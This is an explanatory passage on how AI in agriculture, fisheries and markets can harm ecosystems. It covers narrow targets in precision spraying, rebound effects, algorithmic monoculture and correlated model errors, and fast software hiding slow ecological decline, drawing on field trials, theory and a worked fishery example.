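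Waste-sorting robots provide an analogy, although they are not direct evidence about ecosystems. The robotics researcher whose model failed at a second recycling plant blamed differences in lighting and in what people throw away, which also changes with the seasons. The machine learning lead at a robotics company told Schön and colleagues that the company had tried to build one model for all waste and had given up. It now adapts its models to each plant and corrects the robot's mistakes as they appear, which can take one person as little as a week. Transfer bias is therefore often fixable, but someone has to pay for the local work. A recycling company may find this worthwhile for one plant, but a vendor is unlikely to do it for a two-hectare farm. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) similarly advises poorer countries to adapt AI to local conditions instead of simply importing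 it.

A model can also become unsuitable for the place where its training data were collected. If the climate warms or a lake crosses an ecological threshold, the conditions that produced those data no longer exist. Computer scientists call this concept drift.

Interpretation bias arises when a system works as its designer intended but the user draws the wrong conclusion from it. In the 2021 paper's example, many farmers use precision tools to apply more nitrogen fertilizer, not less, in the hope of higher yields. Of the examples for the three biases, this one comes closest to an observed environmental harm, since nitrogen that crops do not take up can pollute water. But a farmer who wants the highest possible yield may understand the tool and simply have a different aim from its designer. Clearer instructions would help a confused farmer, but getting one who had deliberately chosen yield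 to use less fertilizer would require a different price or a limit on its use.

*Beyond the model*, published by the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes a plainer case of misunderstanding. Users of one farm advisory app had trouble finding the temperature, prices and language options because they often tapped the text labels instead of the icons beside them, a problem that a more accurate model would not have fixed.

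### What a single target leaves out

Software can do damage if its target is too narrow, even when its data are good and its user understands it. Suppose a program chooses how much to spray by maximizing this year's crop value minus this year's herbicide bill. That calculation omits the weed seeds left in the soil, so the program will spray less for a net gain of one dollar this year, no matter how many seeds remain. A fuller target would also subtract the cost of those seeds in later years, which someone would first have to estimate.

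*Weed population impacts using targeted herbicide applications with a precision sprayer* (Avent, Norsworthy and colleagues, 2025) reports a three-year field trial on 18 soybean plots in Keiser, Arkansas. The researchers gave every plot the same blanket treatment at planting. After the crop emerged, they sprayed six plots completely, six with the See & Spray precision sprayer at its highest sensitivity, and six with it at its lowest. The main weed was Palmer amaranth, a pigweed that has evolved resistance to several herbicides.

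The lowest setting did well by the usual measures. In the first spraying after the crop emerged, the machine sprayed an average of 41% of the area, compared with 58% at the highest setting. *Precision agriculture research measures effectiveness of See & Spray technology* (Lovett, 2025) reports that the soybeans also yielded about four bushels more per acre, probably because the herbicide injured fewer of them. But the number of weeds counted at spraying time rose thirteenfold, from 867 per hectare in the first year to 2,870 in the second and 11,300 in the third. On the other plots, weed density did not increase over the three years.

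This happened because the sprayer missed many small weeds at the lowest sensitivity setting, and by the next spraying the survivors were too large to kill. In earlier experiments, the chance of hitting a pigweed less than an inch tall was about 55% at this setting, compared with over 99% with blanket spraying. At harvest, the low-sensitivity plots in Keiser averaged 1,380 pigweeds per hectare that could reproduce, compared with 343 at the highest sensitivity and 268 after blanket spraying.

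The seeds accumulated in the soil much as phosphorus accumulates in a lake's sediment. To measure them, the researchers took 20 soil samples from each plot, kept some of the soil in a greenhouse and counted the seedlings over about six months. Between the start and end of the trial, the number of pigweed seedlings rose by 2,246 per square meter at the lowest sensitivity, 1,077 at the highest and 783 under blanket spraying. The paper's abstract nevertheless reports no increase at the highest sensitivity or under blanket spraying. Few farmers would take such measurements, and one who looked only at the yield and the herbicide bill would have been pleased with the lowest sensitivity.

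This trial is good evidence that pursuing a narrow target can degrade something nobody is monitoring. The evidence is limited to one field, a scaled-down machine and a weed among crops, which is very different from the collapse of a wild ecosystem. The trial also supports the technology, because at the highest setting the sprayer still left about half the area unsprayed, with no clear increase in weeds in the field. Norsworthy recommends that setting in most situations. The harm came from a choice of setting that a farmer can reverse, although the seeds will remain in the soil for some time afterwards.

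John Deere's prices could make that choice harder. In 2025 the company charged $5 for each acre of growing crop that the machine left unsprayed. Farmers pay only when they save herbicide, which seems fair, but both the farmer and the company gain right away when the machine sprays less, and neither party's accounts include the weed seeds left in the field. There is no sign that the fee has led anyone to choose a low setting, and a flat annual license, new for 2026, removes the link for customers who buy it. A farmer who owns the land also has a good reason to think about next year's weeds, though a tenant whose lease is about to end has less.

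Ecologists described this sort of trap long before farmers used AI. Holling had warned against managing nature for a constant output, and in *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management*, Holling and Meffe (1996) extended that warning to the agencies that do the managing. The early results are often good, even as the ecosystem loses resilience. The agency then focuses on controlling the system more efficiently and drops research and monitoring, so nobody is watching for changes in the ecosystem when they come. Meanwhile, the surrounding economy grows to depend on the output. Holling and Meffe thought the underlying mistake was to assume that the problem is simple, well defined and roughly linear, when the natural world is none of these.

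The Arkansas trial fits this account only in part. Early success hid a slow decline, but researchers were monitoring the field and found the problem within three years. With cheap cameras and satellites, AI could restore much of the monitoring that agencies tend to cut. But it could also give managers so many precise figures about the target that they feel well informed while overlooking everything else.

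Holling and Meffe proposed a "Golden Rule" that managers should retain the critical types and ranges of natural variation. Designers of forestry software could follow this rule by requiring a minimum spread of tree ages and species and letting the software maximize timber only within that limit. The forest would usually yield less timber than a uniform plantation, so an owner would have to accept the lost income or be compensated for it.

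Tzachor and others raised the same concern about farm AI early on, in 2022. They pointed out that earlier technologies had raised yields but also brought new pests, pollution and lost biodiversity, and they expected AI to repeat the pattern if its designers put yield ahead of ecological health. Schön and colleagues quote their related warning that widespread use could leave food supply chains open to "cascading accidents and cyberattacks". This forecast drew on the history of farming, with few cases involving AI. Tzachor and the others wanted developers to begin with closely supervised test sites where failures would do little damage. The trial in Keiser served much the same purpose, although John Deere was already selling the sprayer when the trial began.

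Galaz and colleagues expected automation aimed at narrow targets to reshape whole landscapes. Automation seems to pay best on large farms, which can spread its fixed costs over more land, so it could encourage farmers to merge fields and grow fewer kinds of crops. Such landscapes produce high yields but support fewer pollinators and natural enemies of pests. Galaz and colleagues acknowledged that AI's contribution would be hard to measure, because many other factors also change land use. A convincing study would need to compare similar districts that adopted the technology at different times, and track field size and crop variety in each.

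### When savings lead to more use

The rebound effect, in which greater efficiency raises total use, can cancel part or all of a saving. The economist William Jevons described it in 1865, after noticing that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's demand for coal.

Suppose software cuts the nitrogen needed for each ton of wheat by 10%. Wheat becomes cheaper to grow, so farmers plant more of it. If the harvest grows by 5%, total nitrogen use still falls by about 5.5%. If it grows by more than about 11%, total use rises, and farmers may have plowed up new land as well. See & Spray cuts the use of some herbicides by roughly half, so the treated area would have to double to cancel the saving. A complete rebound is therefore much less likely for spot spraying than for a tool that trims a few percent from a farm's costs.

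The size of the rebound depends on demand. People do not eat much more bread when wheat becomes cheaper, which limits the rebound. But farmers also sell grain for animal feed and fuel, and those markets can absorb much more. A region that exports its crops can plant more even if world demand barely changes, although other regions may then plant less.

The food security expert whom Schön and colleagues interviewed could imagine AI "supercharging" the rebound effect in farming and leading to unsustainable overproduction. The machine learning lead at the waste robotics company had a similar "pessimist view" of recycling, in which manufacturers use recycled material in addition to all the new material they can get. Schön and colleagues consider the rebound effect one of the best-supported mechanisms in their framework, and it has a long history in other industries. For AI in farming, though,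 the interviews provide only an expectation. John Deere's figures don't show whether the effect occurs either, because they compare treated fields with the same fields under blanket spraying. Regional totals for herbicide, fertilizer and cropland would be more informative.

### Knowledge that farmers stop using

The food security expert worried that people might forget edible wild plants as well as farming techniques, since they may stop learning about species that the software leaves out. Galaz and colleagues had made the related point in 2021 that communities develop local farming practices over generations, often as part of their culture and religion, and that some of these practices have helped them through droughts and other shocks. People use much of this knowledge without ever writing it down, so it rarely appears in training data.

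For decades, agricultural researchers have studied wheat, rice and corn more than crops such as cassava, sorghum and quinoa that matter to many of the poorest farmers. An app trained on this research will give better advice about corn than about sorghum. Farmers who rely on it may then plant more corn, which produces more data about corn and could widen that gap. If the corn later fails in a drought, fewer people will remember how to grow sorghum instead.

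AI might also help preserve knowledge. The biodiversity expert told Schön and colleagues that specialists who can identify spiders, for example, are dying out, and that researchers now hope to transfer these specialists' knowledge to AI. Software could record a farmer's methods in the same way, if the farmer agreed and the developers thought them worth recording. But a record cannot fully replace practice, since someone who has read how to graft a tree may still fail at the first few attempts.

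The interviewees predicted a loss of local knowledge, but the interviews do not document one, and such knowledge also disappears for many other reasons, such as farmers' children moving to the city. To separate these causes, researchers could introduce an advisory app in some villages a few years before others, then ask farmers in both groups to plan a dry season without it. They would also need to test the farmers before introducing the app, to establish who knew the older methods to begin with.

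## What is lost when many decisions rely on similar models

If farmers in one village rely on an app and forget how to grow sorghum, they can still ask the next village, but there may be nobody left to ask if every village relies on the same app. Algorithmic homogenization means that decisions grow more alike because many decision-makers use the same or similar models. It can happen even when the app gives each farmer better advice than before, so a study of a single farm would not detect it.

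### Redundancy in name only

Ecologists have long studied the value of such differences. In *Response diversity, ecosystem change, and resilience*, Elmqvist and colleagues (2003) drew attention to response diversity, the variation in how species that perform the same function react to the same disturbance. They thought it mattered most when an ecosystem has to renew itself after a change.

If the algae-eating reef fish described earlier all left the reef at the same water temperature, a heat wave would remove every grazer at once, and five species would protect the reef no better than one. Nash and colleagues write that redundancy maintains a function only if the species respond to a disturbance in different ways. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Just keep swimming* (2017) describes research led by Sonia Bejarano on plant-eating reef fish. It suggested that animals with similar jobs may react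 to stress in subtly different ways, so the job gets done across a broader range of conditions.

Walker, Crépin and colleagues (2023) applied the idea to society in *Response diversity as a sustainability strategy*. The paper, which grew out of meetings held by the Beijer Institute, compares response diversity to an investor's mixed portfolio. They argue that people often ignore this kind of diversity in food production, transport and public health, and that societies now have to design and manage it deliberately. A farmer with two fields of the same wheat variety can usually rely on one if the other fails, but a fungus that attacks that variety can destroy both.

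The reasoning is sound, but *Expert-led priorities for a response diversity research agenda in ecology* (Ross, Barros and colleagues, 2026) reports that empirical work tying response diversity to ecological stability is rare. In its survey of 69 researchers in the field, only ten thought the term had a widely accepted definition, and those ten did not agree on what it was. Several respondents asked "response to what?" The question matters because crop varieties that differ in their tolerance of drought may all die of the same disease. A dominant species that reacts badly can also outweigh the steadying effect of all the others. Ecologists can therefore rarely say how much stability a given amount of variety provides.

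### Why a hundred farms can behave like two

Statistics gives a more exact account of what similarity costs. Suppose there are *n* farms, and each farm's yield varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s*. Suppose also that the yields of any two farms have a correlation of *r*. At *r* = 0, one farm's bad year gives no clue about another's, and at *r* = 1 all the yields rise and fall together. The variance of the average yield is

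$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{ns^2 + n(n-1)rs^2}{n^2} = s^2\left[r + \frac{1-r}{n}\right]$$

The middle expression adds up the variance of every farm and the covariance of every pair, then divides by *n*². In the final form, only the second term in the brackets shrinks as the number of farms grows.

For example, if *r* is 0, the standard deviation of the average yield of 100 farms is 0.10*s*, because good and bad luck on different farms largely cancel out. If *r* is 0.6, it is about 0.78*s*, and even a million farms would only reduce it to 0.77*s*. The 100 farms would then smooth out bad years less well than two independent farms.

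Suppose each farm's yield typically varies by 20% around its normal level and follows a bell curve. In a bad year of the kind that comes about once in forty years, the region's harvest would fall by about 4% if the farms were independent and by about 31% if *r* were 0.6. This difference would show up only in the regional total, not in any one farmer's records, because each farm's long-run average yield and its variation, *s*, are the same in both cases.

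Software would probably have a smaller effect than this. Neighboring farms share weather and pests, so *r* was never zero, and farmers' decisions account for only part of the variation in yields. Suppose they account for a fifth of the variance and the rest is independent luck. Even if every farm made the same mistakes, *r* would only reach 0.2. The standard deviation of the average would then be 0.46*s*, still more than four times the figure for independent farms.

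A good model might also make each farm's harvests steadier. If a shared model halved every farm's variability but raised *r* from 0 to 0.6, the standard deviation of the regional average would still rise from 0.10*s* to 0.39*s*. Each farmer would be safer and so have a good reason to adopt the model, even though the region's harvests would become less predictable.

### When a more accurate algorithm makes everyone worse off

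Sharing a model can also do harm in ordinary years. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan (2021) showed this for hiring in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, where "monoculture" means that all decision-makers use the same algorithm. Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same list. The firms then choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked person still available.

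If two firms buy the same algorithm's ranking of job candidates, the firm that chooses second gets whoever is next on the list. If it used its own judgment instead, it would assess the remaining candidates afresh and might notice someone the algorithm had ranked too low. Its judgment is less accurate than the algorithm's, but it adds information that the first firm did not have.

Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. A firm's own judgment puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. Suppose also that rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the models Kleinberg and Raghavan studied, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it has in the wrong order. The average value of a firm's hire is as follows.

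| The firm uses | The other firm uses its own judgment | The other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own judgment | 2.241 | 2.229 |
| The algorithm | 2.277 | 2.236 |

A firm gets a better hire by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore adopt it and get hires worth 2.236, although each would have got a hire worth 2.241 if both had used their own judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that with two firms under the Mallows model, there is always a more accurate algorithm that both would choose and that would leave both worse off, however good their own judgment is and whatever the candidates are worth.

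The loss is usually small. It is about 0.25% in the table and about 4% in an example that Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated with a different pattern of errors. With three firms, they found average values of 0.551 for the shared algorithm and 0.552 for separate judgments. The loss disappears if the algorithm is much more accurate than people. Under another standard ranking model, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. With some patterns of error, the second firm does better by using the same list as the first.

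Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, later proved that when firms choose their own sources of advice, the total value of their hires is at least half the best total they could have achieved. This holds for any number of firms, provided that no hire has a negative value and that every source is more likely to rank two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If the sources are badly biased, the loss can be arbitrarily large. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, showed that results can improve drastically when firms account for the crowding instead of simply following the list.

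The 2021 theorem is therefore weak evidence of large losses and more useful as a warning about testing. A developer could compare the algorithm with human judgment at one firm after another, find that it did better every time, and still miss its effect on the firms as a group.

### Different brands, similar mistakes

Buying models from different developers helps only if those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this on a large scale in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. Accurate models often agree because they are right, so the researchers looked at multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair had answered wrongly and counted how often they had picked the same wrong answer.

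On a set of 14,042 questions, most pairs among 71 models chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict. When both models in a pair were wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. On a harder set of 12,032 questions, with 349 models, the average was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same underlying architecture tended to share more mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of the remaining mistakes could be common to all of them.

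Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. In one version, 20 firms each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, fewer than 1% would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20% received none. Applying to 20 firms therefore gave applicants far fewer than 20 separate chances, even though the firms used a variety of models. Some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable, so the 20% figure does not measure unfair rejections.

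Nikhil Garg, who worked on the study of correlated errors, and Raghavan, who worked on the hiring theorem, helped establish this concern but have since questioned how to measure it. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) point out that a comparison with random guessing treats every wrong answer as equally likely. Some wrong answers are more common than others, so two students may both write that Sydney is the capital of Australia without either having copied from the other.

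A reanalysis of models' answers on the same two test sets used a statistical model that allows some questions to be harder than others. Most of the excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Judged against this baseline, much of the apparent monoculture came from differences in how hard the questions were.

A second experiment made this result less reassuring. When Jo and colleagues applied the same analysis to OpenAI's models alone, the models looked almost unrelated, although they probably have a lot in common. The similarity reappeared as the researchers added other companies' models. If every model in a group fails on a question, the analysis classes the question as hard, because it includes no other model that answered correctly. A group of nearly identical models can therefore look diverse. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently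 flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement, so there is no neutral measure of how much agreement is too much.

The reason the models fail together matters less for a region's food supply than for judging the models. If all the models miss a drought because droughts are hard to predict, the farms that rely on them still fail together, and the variance formula still applies. The reason does matter for choosing a remedy. If the models share a flaw, farmers could buy software that lacks it, but if the drought was unpredictable, they need a mixture of crops or a reserve of grain. The reason also matters for deciding how much to blame AI. Farmers using their own judgment might have missed the same drought, so the sensible baseline is what they would have done without the software.

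Some shared flaws come from the data. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, suggested that systems with common components, such as a dataset, would tend to fail the same people. Cohen, Jon Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, worked out when developers can avoid this without collecting more data. Because training involves random choices, a developer can train several different versions of a model on the same data. A mistake that depends on those choices is unlikely to appear in every version. But if the data contain no examples of a rare group, all the versions may fail on that group.

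If a dataset is just large enough to include, on average, one farm with a rare type of soil, there is about a 37% chance that it includes none. Tripling the dataset cuts that chance to about 5%, but only if the additional farms come from the same wide range. Another million pictures from large industrial farms would not help if the rare soil occurs only on smallholdings.

### Forecasts, and whether people absorb the errors

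Forecasting is closer than answering exam questions to managing fisheries and farms, because a manager who sets a catch limit relies on a prediction. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the variance formula, averaging three such models reduces error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones. The outcomes were already known, but excluding the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference to the result. The companies have since replaced all three models.

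That figure probably exaggerates how alike the models are. Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Two forecasters who always say something close to 50%, with small, unrelated differences, would each have an error of about +0.5 whenever the answer is no and about −0.5 whenever it is yes. Their errors would correlate almost perfectly, even though all they have in common is not knowing the answer. Spiro contrasts the models with human forecasters, whose errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. That comparison is fair only if the human figures come from equally uncertain questions and use the same definition of error.

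Spiro then tested whether people had absorbed the models' errors. For 179 questions that were open when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he compared the Metaculus community's forecasts from before the release with those from early 2023. The community had moved toward the models' answers, but it had also moved toward the truth. After accounting for the shift toward the truth, he found no clear influence from the models.

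This result is only mildly reassuring. Spiro calculated that the test had a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. The later forecasts began only two months after ChatGPT's release, and he compared them with the answers of models that did not yet exist. Metaculus users were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to them. A farmer who consults an app every week and has no better source has much more reason to defer to it.

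The study also suggests that some of the shared errors began with people. Across five subject areas, the community's biases before ChatGPT closely resembled those of the models, which learned from what people had written. Five areas are too few to establish this, and the resemblance disappeared in later questions. But if some of the errors did begin with people, returning to human judgment would restore less independence than critics of AI might hope.

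### Jobs are rationed, but crop failures are not

In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) give the most thorough defense of monoculture. They warn against condemning it based on a quick analogy with crops, and they find several common objections weak, including the fear that a shared algorithm will shut more people out of work. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people will be left without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, although sharing an algorithm affects which ten.

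That reply depends on the number of jobs being fixed, but the number of fields that can fail is not. If 100 farms plant a variety that cannot survive a drought, all 100 can lose their crop, and the region has less food. Hiring also differs from fishing because only one firm can hire the top candidate, which forces the others to look further down the list. A hundred boats can follow the same recommendation to the same shoal, and each of them takes fish from the stock. Hedden and Raghavan say that their analysis mainly covers domains that resemble hiring, and they leave differently structured ones to later work.

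In ecosystems, the errors add up physically. The model lake described earlier loses its clear state if it receives more than about 1.00 gram of phosphorus per square meter a year. Suppose the 100 farms around it aim for a combined input of 0.9 grams, but each gets its dose wrong year after year. If every farm made the same error of one standard deviation, the total would change by 0.2 grams. If the errors are independent, the chance that the total stays above the threshold is less than one in a million. If they have a correlation of 0.6, it is about one in four. The average farm's error is no larger in the second case, but one farm's excess is less likely to be offset by another's shortfall.

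The same arithmetic shows that diversity does not always help. If the farms aimed for 1.1 grams, the lake would almost certainly turn murky if their errors were independent, but would have about a one-in-four chance of staying clear if their errors were correlated. Diversity reduces the swings around an average, so it protects an ecosystem only if the average is safe. If all the farmers use too much fertilizer, they need to use less, even if they use it in different ways.

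Part of Hedden and Raghavan's defense does apply to fertilizer. They argue that a developer could combine many algorithms into one "ensemble", for example by averaging their estimates. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms that all used an ensemble chose the best people. Firms with separate algorithms did almost as well, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. Suppose ten fertilizer models make independent errors, and ten farms follow each model. The errors partly cancel out across the region. If all 100 farms instead follow the average of the ten models, the error in the region's total is just as small, and each farm gets better advice. The benefit shrinks if the models learned from the same data and make the same mistakes.

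Averaging cannot replace response diversity, however. An ensemble might correctly identify the wheat variety with the highest expected yield and recommend it to every farm in the region. One fungus could then destroy the crop, even though there was no error to average away. By contrast, a designer could build a single model that spread several varieties across the region. The number of models is therefore a poor measure of the danger, which depends on how varied the resulting decisions are and whether they would react differently to the same shock.

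Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm can profit from finding good people whom its rivals' algorithm has missed. Farmers have a similar incentive to plant different crops from their neighbors. If all the neighbors grow corn, the price of corn falls, and a farmer who planted sorghum may do very well in a year when the corn fails. But a farmer who keeps phosphorus runoff out of the lake while the neighbors do not will earn nothing extra unless a government or a buyer pays.

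Hedden and Raghavan find the objection about exploration perhaps the most compelling. If many gamblers choosing between two slot machines with unknown payouts see one another's results and always pick the machine with the better record, a few unlucky early plays can put everyone off the better machine for good. If they are split into groups that keep separate records, one group's bad luck does not mislead the rest. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, separate groups identify the better machine more often.

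Hedden and Raghavan note that the proof does not fit hiring, where firms cannot all choose the same candidate and have to try others. It fits seeds much better, since every farm in a region can plant the same variety. The strongest objection to monoculture may therefore apply more fully to farming than to the job market. Even there, the objection would be fairly easy to answer. Hedden and Raghavan point out that a small share of people who ignore the recommendation, or have different tastes, can provide enough exploration for everyone. Agricultural research stations do some of this exploration deliberately through variety trials.

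### Measuring variety in the field

These studies draw their evidence from mathematics, exam questions, résumés and forecasts, and none measured crops, forests or fish catches. The evidence makes a loss of diversity plausible wherever many people follow similar models closely, but it does not show that AI has made the farms, forests or fisheries of any region more alike.

AI could also make decisions less alike. An advisor who visits a district twice a year may give everyone the same recommendation, while an app that uses each field's soil data can give a different one for every field. John Deere's sprayers likewise treat each patch of a field according to the weeds in it. But if the model behind the sprayers regularly missed one species of weed, they would leave that species standing on many farms, even though their spraying otherwise varied from patch to patch.

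Researchers can measure response diversity in farming. Kaseva's dissertation on crops and climate compared how species and varieties respond to changing conditions. Forage crops had less response diversity on coarse mineral soils than on clay or organic soils, which suggests that farms on coarse soils are less able to cope with an uncertain climate. The same approach could show whether farmers who adopt an advisory app end up with less response diversity. Counting varieties would not be enough, because ten varieties that all fail in the same drought offer little protection.

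Any such study would have to separate the effect of AI from older pressures. Walker and colleagues cite a 2014 study by Khoury and others on the increasing homogeneity of global food supplies, a trend that began well before advisory chatbots and that resilience researchers treat as a separate trap. One workable design would be to offer an app to randomly chosen farms in a district, then measure over several seasons how closely yields moved together in pairs of app users and pairs of non-users. Because all the farms would face the same weather and prices, any stronger correlation among app users would be a direct estimate of how much the app had added to *r*.

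## Fast algorithms and slow ecological change

A trial that measured crop yields for several seasons could easily outlast the app it was testing, yet several seasons is a very short time for a forest or a fish stock. Researchers call it a scale mismatch when a decision process works at a different speed or over a different area from the system it affects.

Such mismatches are much older than computers. SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches* (2020) gives the example of oaks and elephants, which live long and breed slowly. They need consistent policies for decades, but electoral terms last only five or six years. Mismatches also occur in space. *A mechanistic framework for social–ecological mismatches* (Cumming, 2022) mentions fences that cut across ecological processes, and harvests so extensive that they take a whole adult breeding population. Long-distance trade is a more ambiguous case. It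 can feed a region through a drought, but it also makes buyers much less aware of the damage their food does elsewhere.

AI adds a third, faster timescale to those of regulation and ecological change, which were already mismatched. Software can redirect a fishing fleet in seconds, while an agency may revise its rules once a year and the fish stock may take decades to show the result.

A difference in scale is not harmful in itself. *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales* (Cumming and Dobbs, 2020) compared management permits with ecological data from the Great Barrier Reef. The permits generally covered larger areas than the ecological patterns did, and Cumming and Dobbs proposed that effective management operates at a broader scale than the ecology it manages. So anyone who thinks fast software is dangerous has to explain how its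 speed does harm.

### How a good controller can hide a decline

A thermostat keeps a house at 20°C by turning on the heating whenever the temperature drops. If the insulation slowly rots, the thermometer still reads 20°C, because the thermostat makes up each small loss of heat within minutes. The fuel bill rises, but someone who watches only the thermometer won't notice the problem until the first night the boiler cannot keep up.

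The same thing can happen in a fishery. The one below is an invented illustration, which uses a standard equation for a population that people harvest:

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(1-\frac{N}{K}\right) - C$$

Here *N* is the stock, *K* is the largest stock the sea can support, *r* is the growth rate when fish are scarce, and *C* is the yearly catch. Let *K* be 1,000 and *r* be 0.4. The stock grows fastest at half its maximum size, where it adds *rK*/4, or 100, a year. An agency that wants the largest sustainable catch therefore keeps the stock at 500 and sets a quota of 100.

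Warming then cuts *r* to 0.36. The largest sustainable catch falls to 90, but the quota stays at 100. The stock shrinks by about 10 in the first year, but the loss grows each year because a smaller stock produces fewer young fish.

| Years after the warming | Stock | Largest catch that would stop the decline | Fish-finding ability that keeps each boat's catch steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 90 | 1.00 |
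| 5 | 448 | 89 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 386 | 85 | 1.30 |
| 15 | 290 | 74 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 71 | 24 | 7.01 |

The fish are gone in about 21 years. The agency loses almost nothing by waiting five years to act, but after 20 years it would have to cut the quota by three quarters just to stop the decline.

The last column shows why it might wait. If boats search as they always have, each boat's daily catch falls in step with the stock, and the crews soon notice. But if software makes the boats 2.6% better at finding fish each year, the improvement masks the decline. After ten years, a day's fishing brings in as much as it did at the start, although the stock has shrunk by 23%. After 15 years, the daily catch is down by 15% and the stock by 42%.

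This fishery is unusually fragile because a fixed quota at the maximum leaves no margin for error. With a quota of 80, the stock would have survived the warming and settled at about 667. A rule that let the boats take a fifth of the stock each year would also have prevented the collapse, with the stock settling at about 444 and the catch at 89. But that rule requires an estimate of the stock, and an agency that based its estimate on daily catches would still have believed after ten years that there were 500 fish and allowed a catch of 100. Better fish-finding is therefore not enough to cause a collapse by itself, but it becomes dangerous when the rules have no margin or rely on figures that the software has distorted.

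Something similar happened to the northern cod off Newfoundland and Labrador, long before fleets used AI. In the 1980s, trawlers with sonar kept finding the dense shoals that remained, so their catch rates stayed high while the stock shrank. Government scientists relied partly on those catch rates and overestimated the number of fish. Ministers were also slow to cut quotas, even after the scientists lowered their estimates. Canada closed the fishery in 1992, tens of thousands of people lost their work, and the commercial fishery did not reopen until 2024, with a small quota. Fisheries scientists still disagree about how much unusually cold water contributed to the collapse, alongside overfishing.

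### When the past stops being a guide

A model that forecasts the stock instead of inferring it from catches can also miss the decline. If it was trained on data from before the warming, it will predict that a stock of 500 fish grows by 100 a year. After a catch of 100, it forecasts 500 fish for the following year, but there are 490. This 2% error is far too small to stand out in an ordinary fish survey.

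Retraining helps, but slowly. Five years after the warming, the data for a model that weights the last 20 years equally still includes 15 years from before it, so the model estimates yearly growth at about 97 when the true figure is about 89. A model that used only the last five years would adapt sooner, but it would also be more likely to mistake a few unlucky years for a lasting change.

Galaz and colleagues warned of such concept drift in a 2021 paper. It is harder to correct when an ecosystem enters conditions that nobody has recorded. If the stock has never fallen below 400, the data contain no direct evidence of how it will behave at 200. Under the equation above, the stock would recover once fishing stopped, but a real stock might not, because of hysteresis.

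Such forecasts can sometimes work. Bray and Wang (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, agree that extrapolating from past data to new conditions usually works poorly. But they found regular patterns in how the numbers of plankton, shore-dwelling mollusks and forest species fluctuate, and used these patterns to predict some extremes beyond the historical record. Their method works as long as the patterns hold, which is least certain during a regime shift.

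### What happened in financial markets

Few detailed records exist of software acting faster than the people who oversee an ecosystem can respond, but financial markets, where algorithms now do most of the trading, have records accurate to a fraction of a millisecond. On May 6, 2010, US share indexes fell by more than 5% and rebounded within about half an hour. Prices began to recover soon after an automatic safeguard paused trading in an important futures contract for five seconds.

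*Superconnected, Complex and Ultrafast* (Galaz and Pierre, 2017) describes this "flash crash" and another in April 2013, when someone hijacked the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted false news of an attack on the White House. Automated selling apparently wiped $121 billion off the S&P 500 share index, which then recovered.

Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, searched share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much shorter crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a share's price fell at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8% in total, in under 1.5 seconds, and used the same thresholds for upward spikes. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 0.65 seconds just to realize that the king is in checkmate. The researchers found 18,520 such events, more than ten per trading day.

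They explained these events with a model in which traders react to recent price movements. If each trader looks at the last *m* movements, there are 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> possible strategies. An algorithm that has to act within milliseconds cannot consider much history, so *m* is small and many traders use the same few strategies. Their orders then no longer cancel out, just as similar mistakes on a hundred farms do not, and prices swing more. For 1,000 traders with two strategies each, the formulas give a typical price swing of about 30 units when *m* is 12 (8,192 possible strategies) and at least 144 units when *m* is 3 (16 possible strategies).

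Later evidence points to a simpler cause. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used almost the same definition for 100 heavily traded US shares and found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. But 444 of the 2021 events involved American Airlines shares on a single day, during a scramble by traders who had bet against certain companies, so the counts do not show a steady rise. Most events came just after the main trading session opened or closed, when few orders were waiting. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened beforehand, and the largest jumps tended to follow small trades. Henrichs and colleagues conclude that many of these events probably begin when traders cancel waiting orders, so that the next trade moves the price a long way. Both people and algorithms can cause this. The researchers did not have the full list of waiting orders and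 do not rule out other mechanisms.

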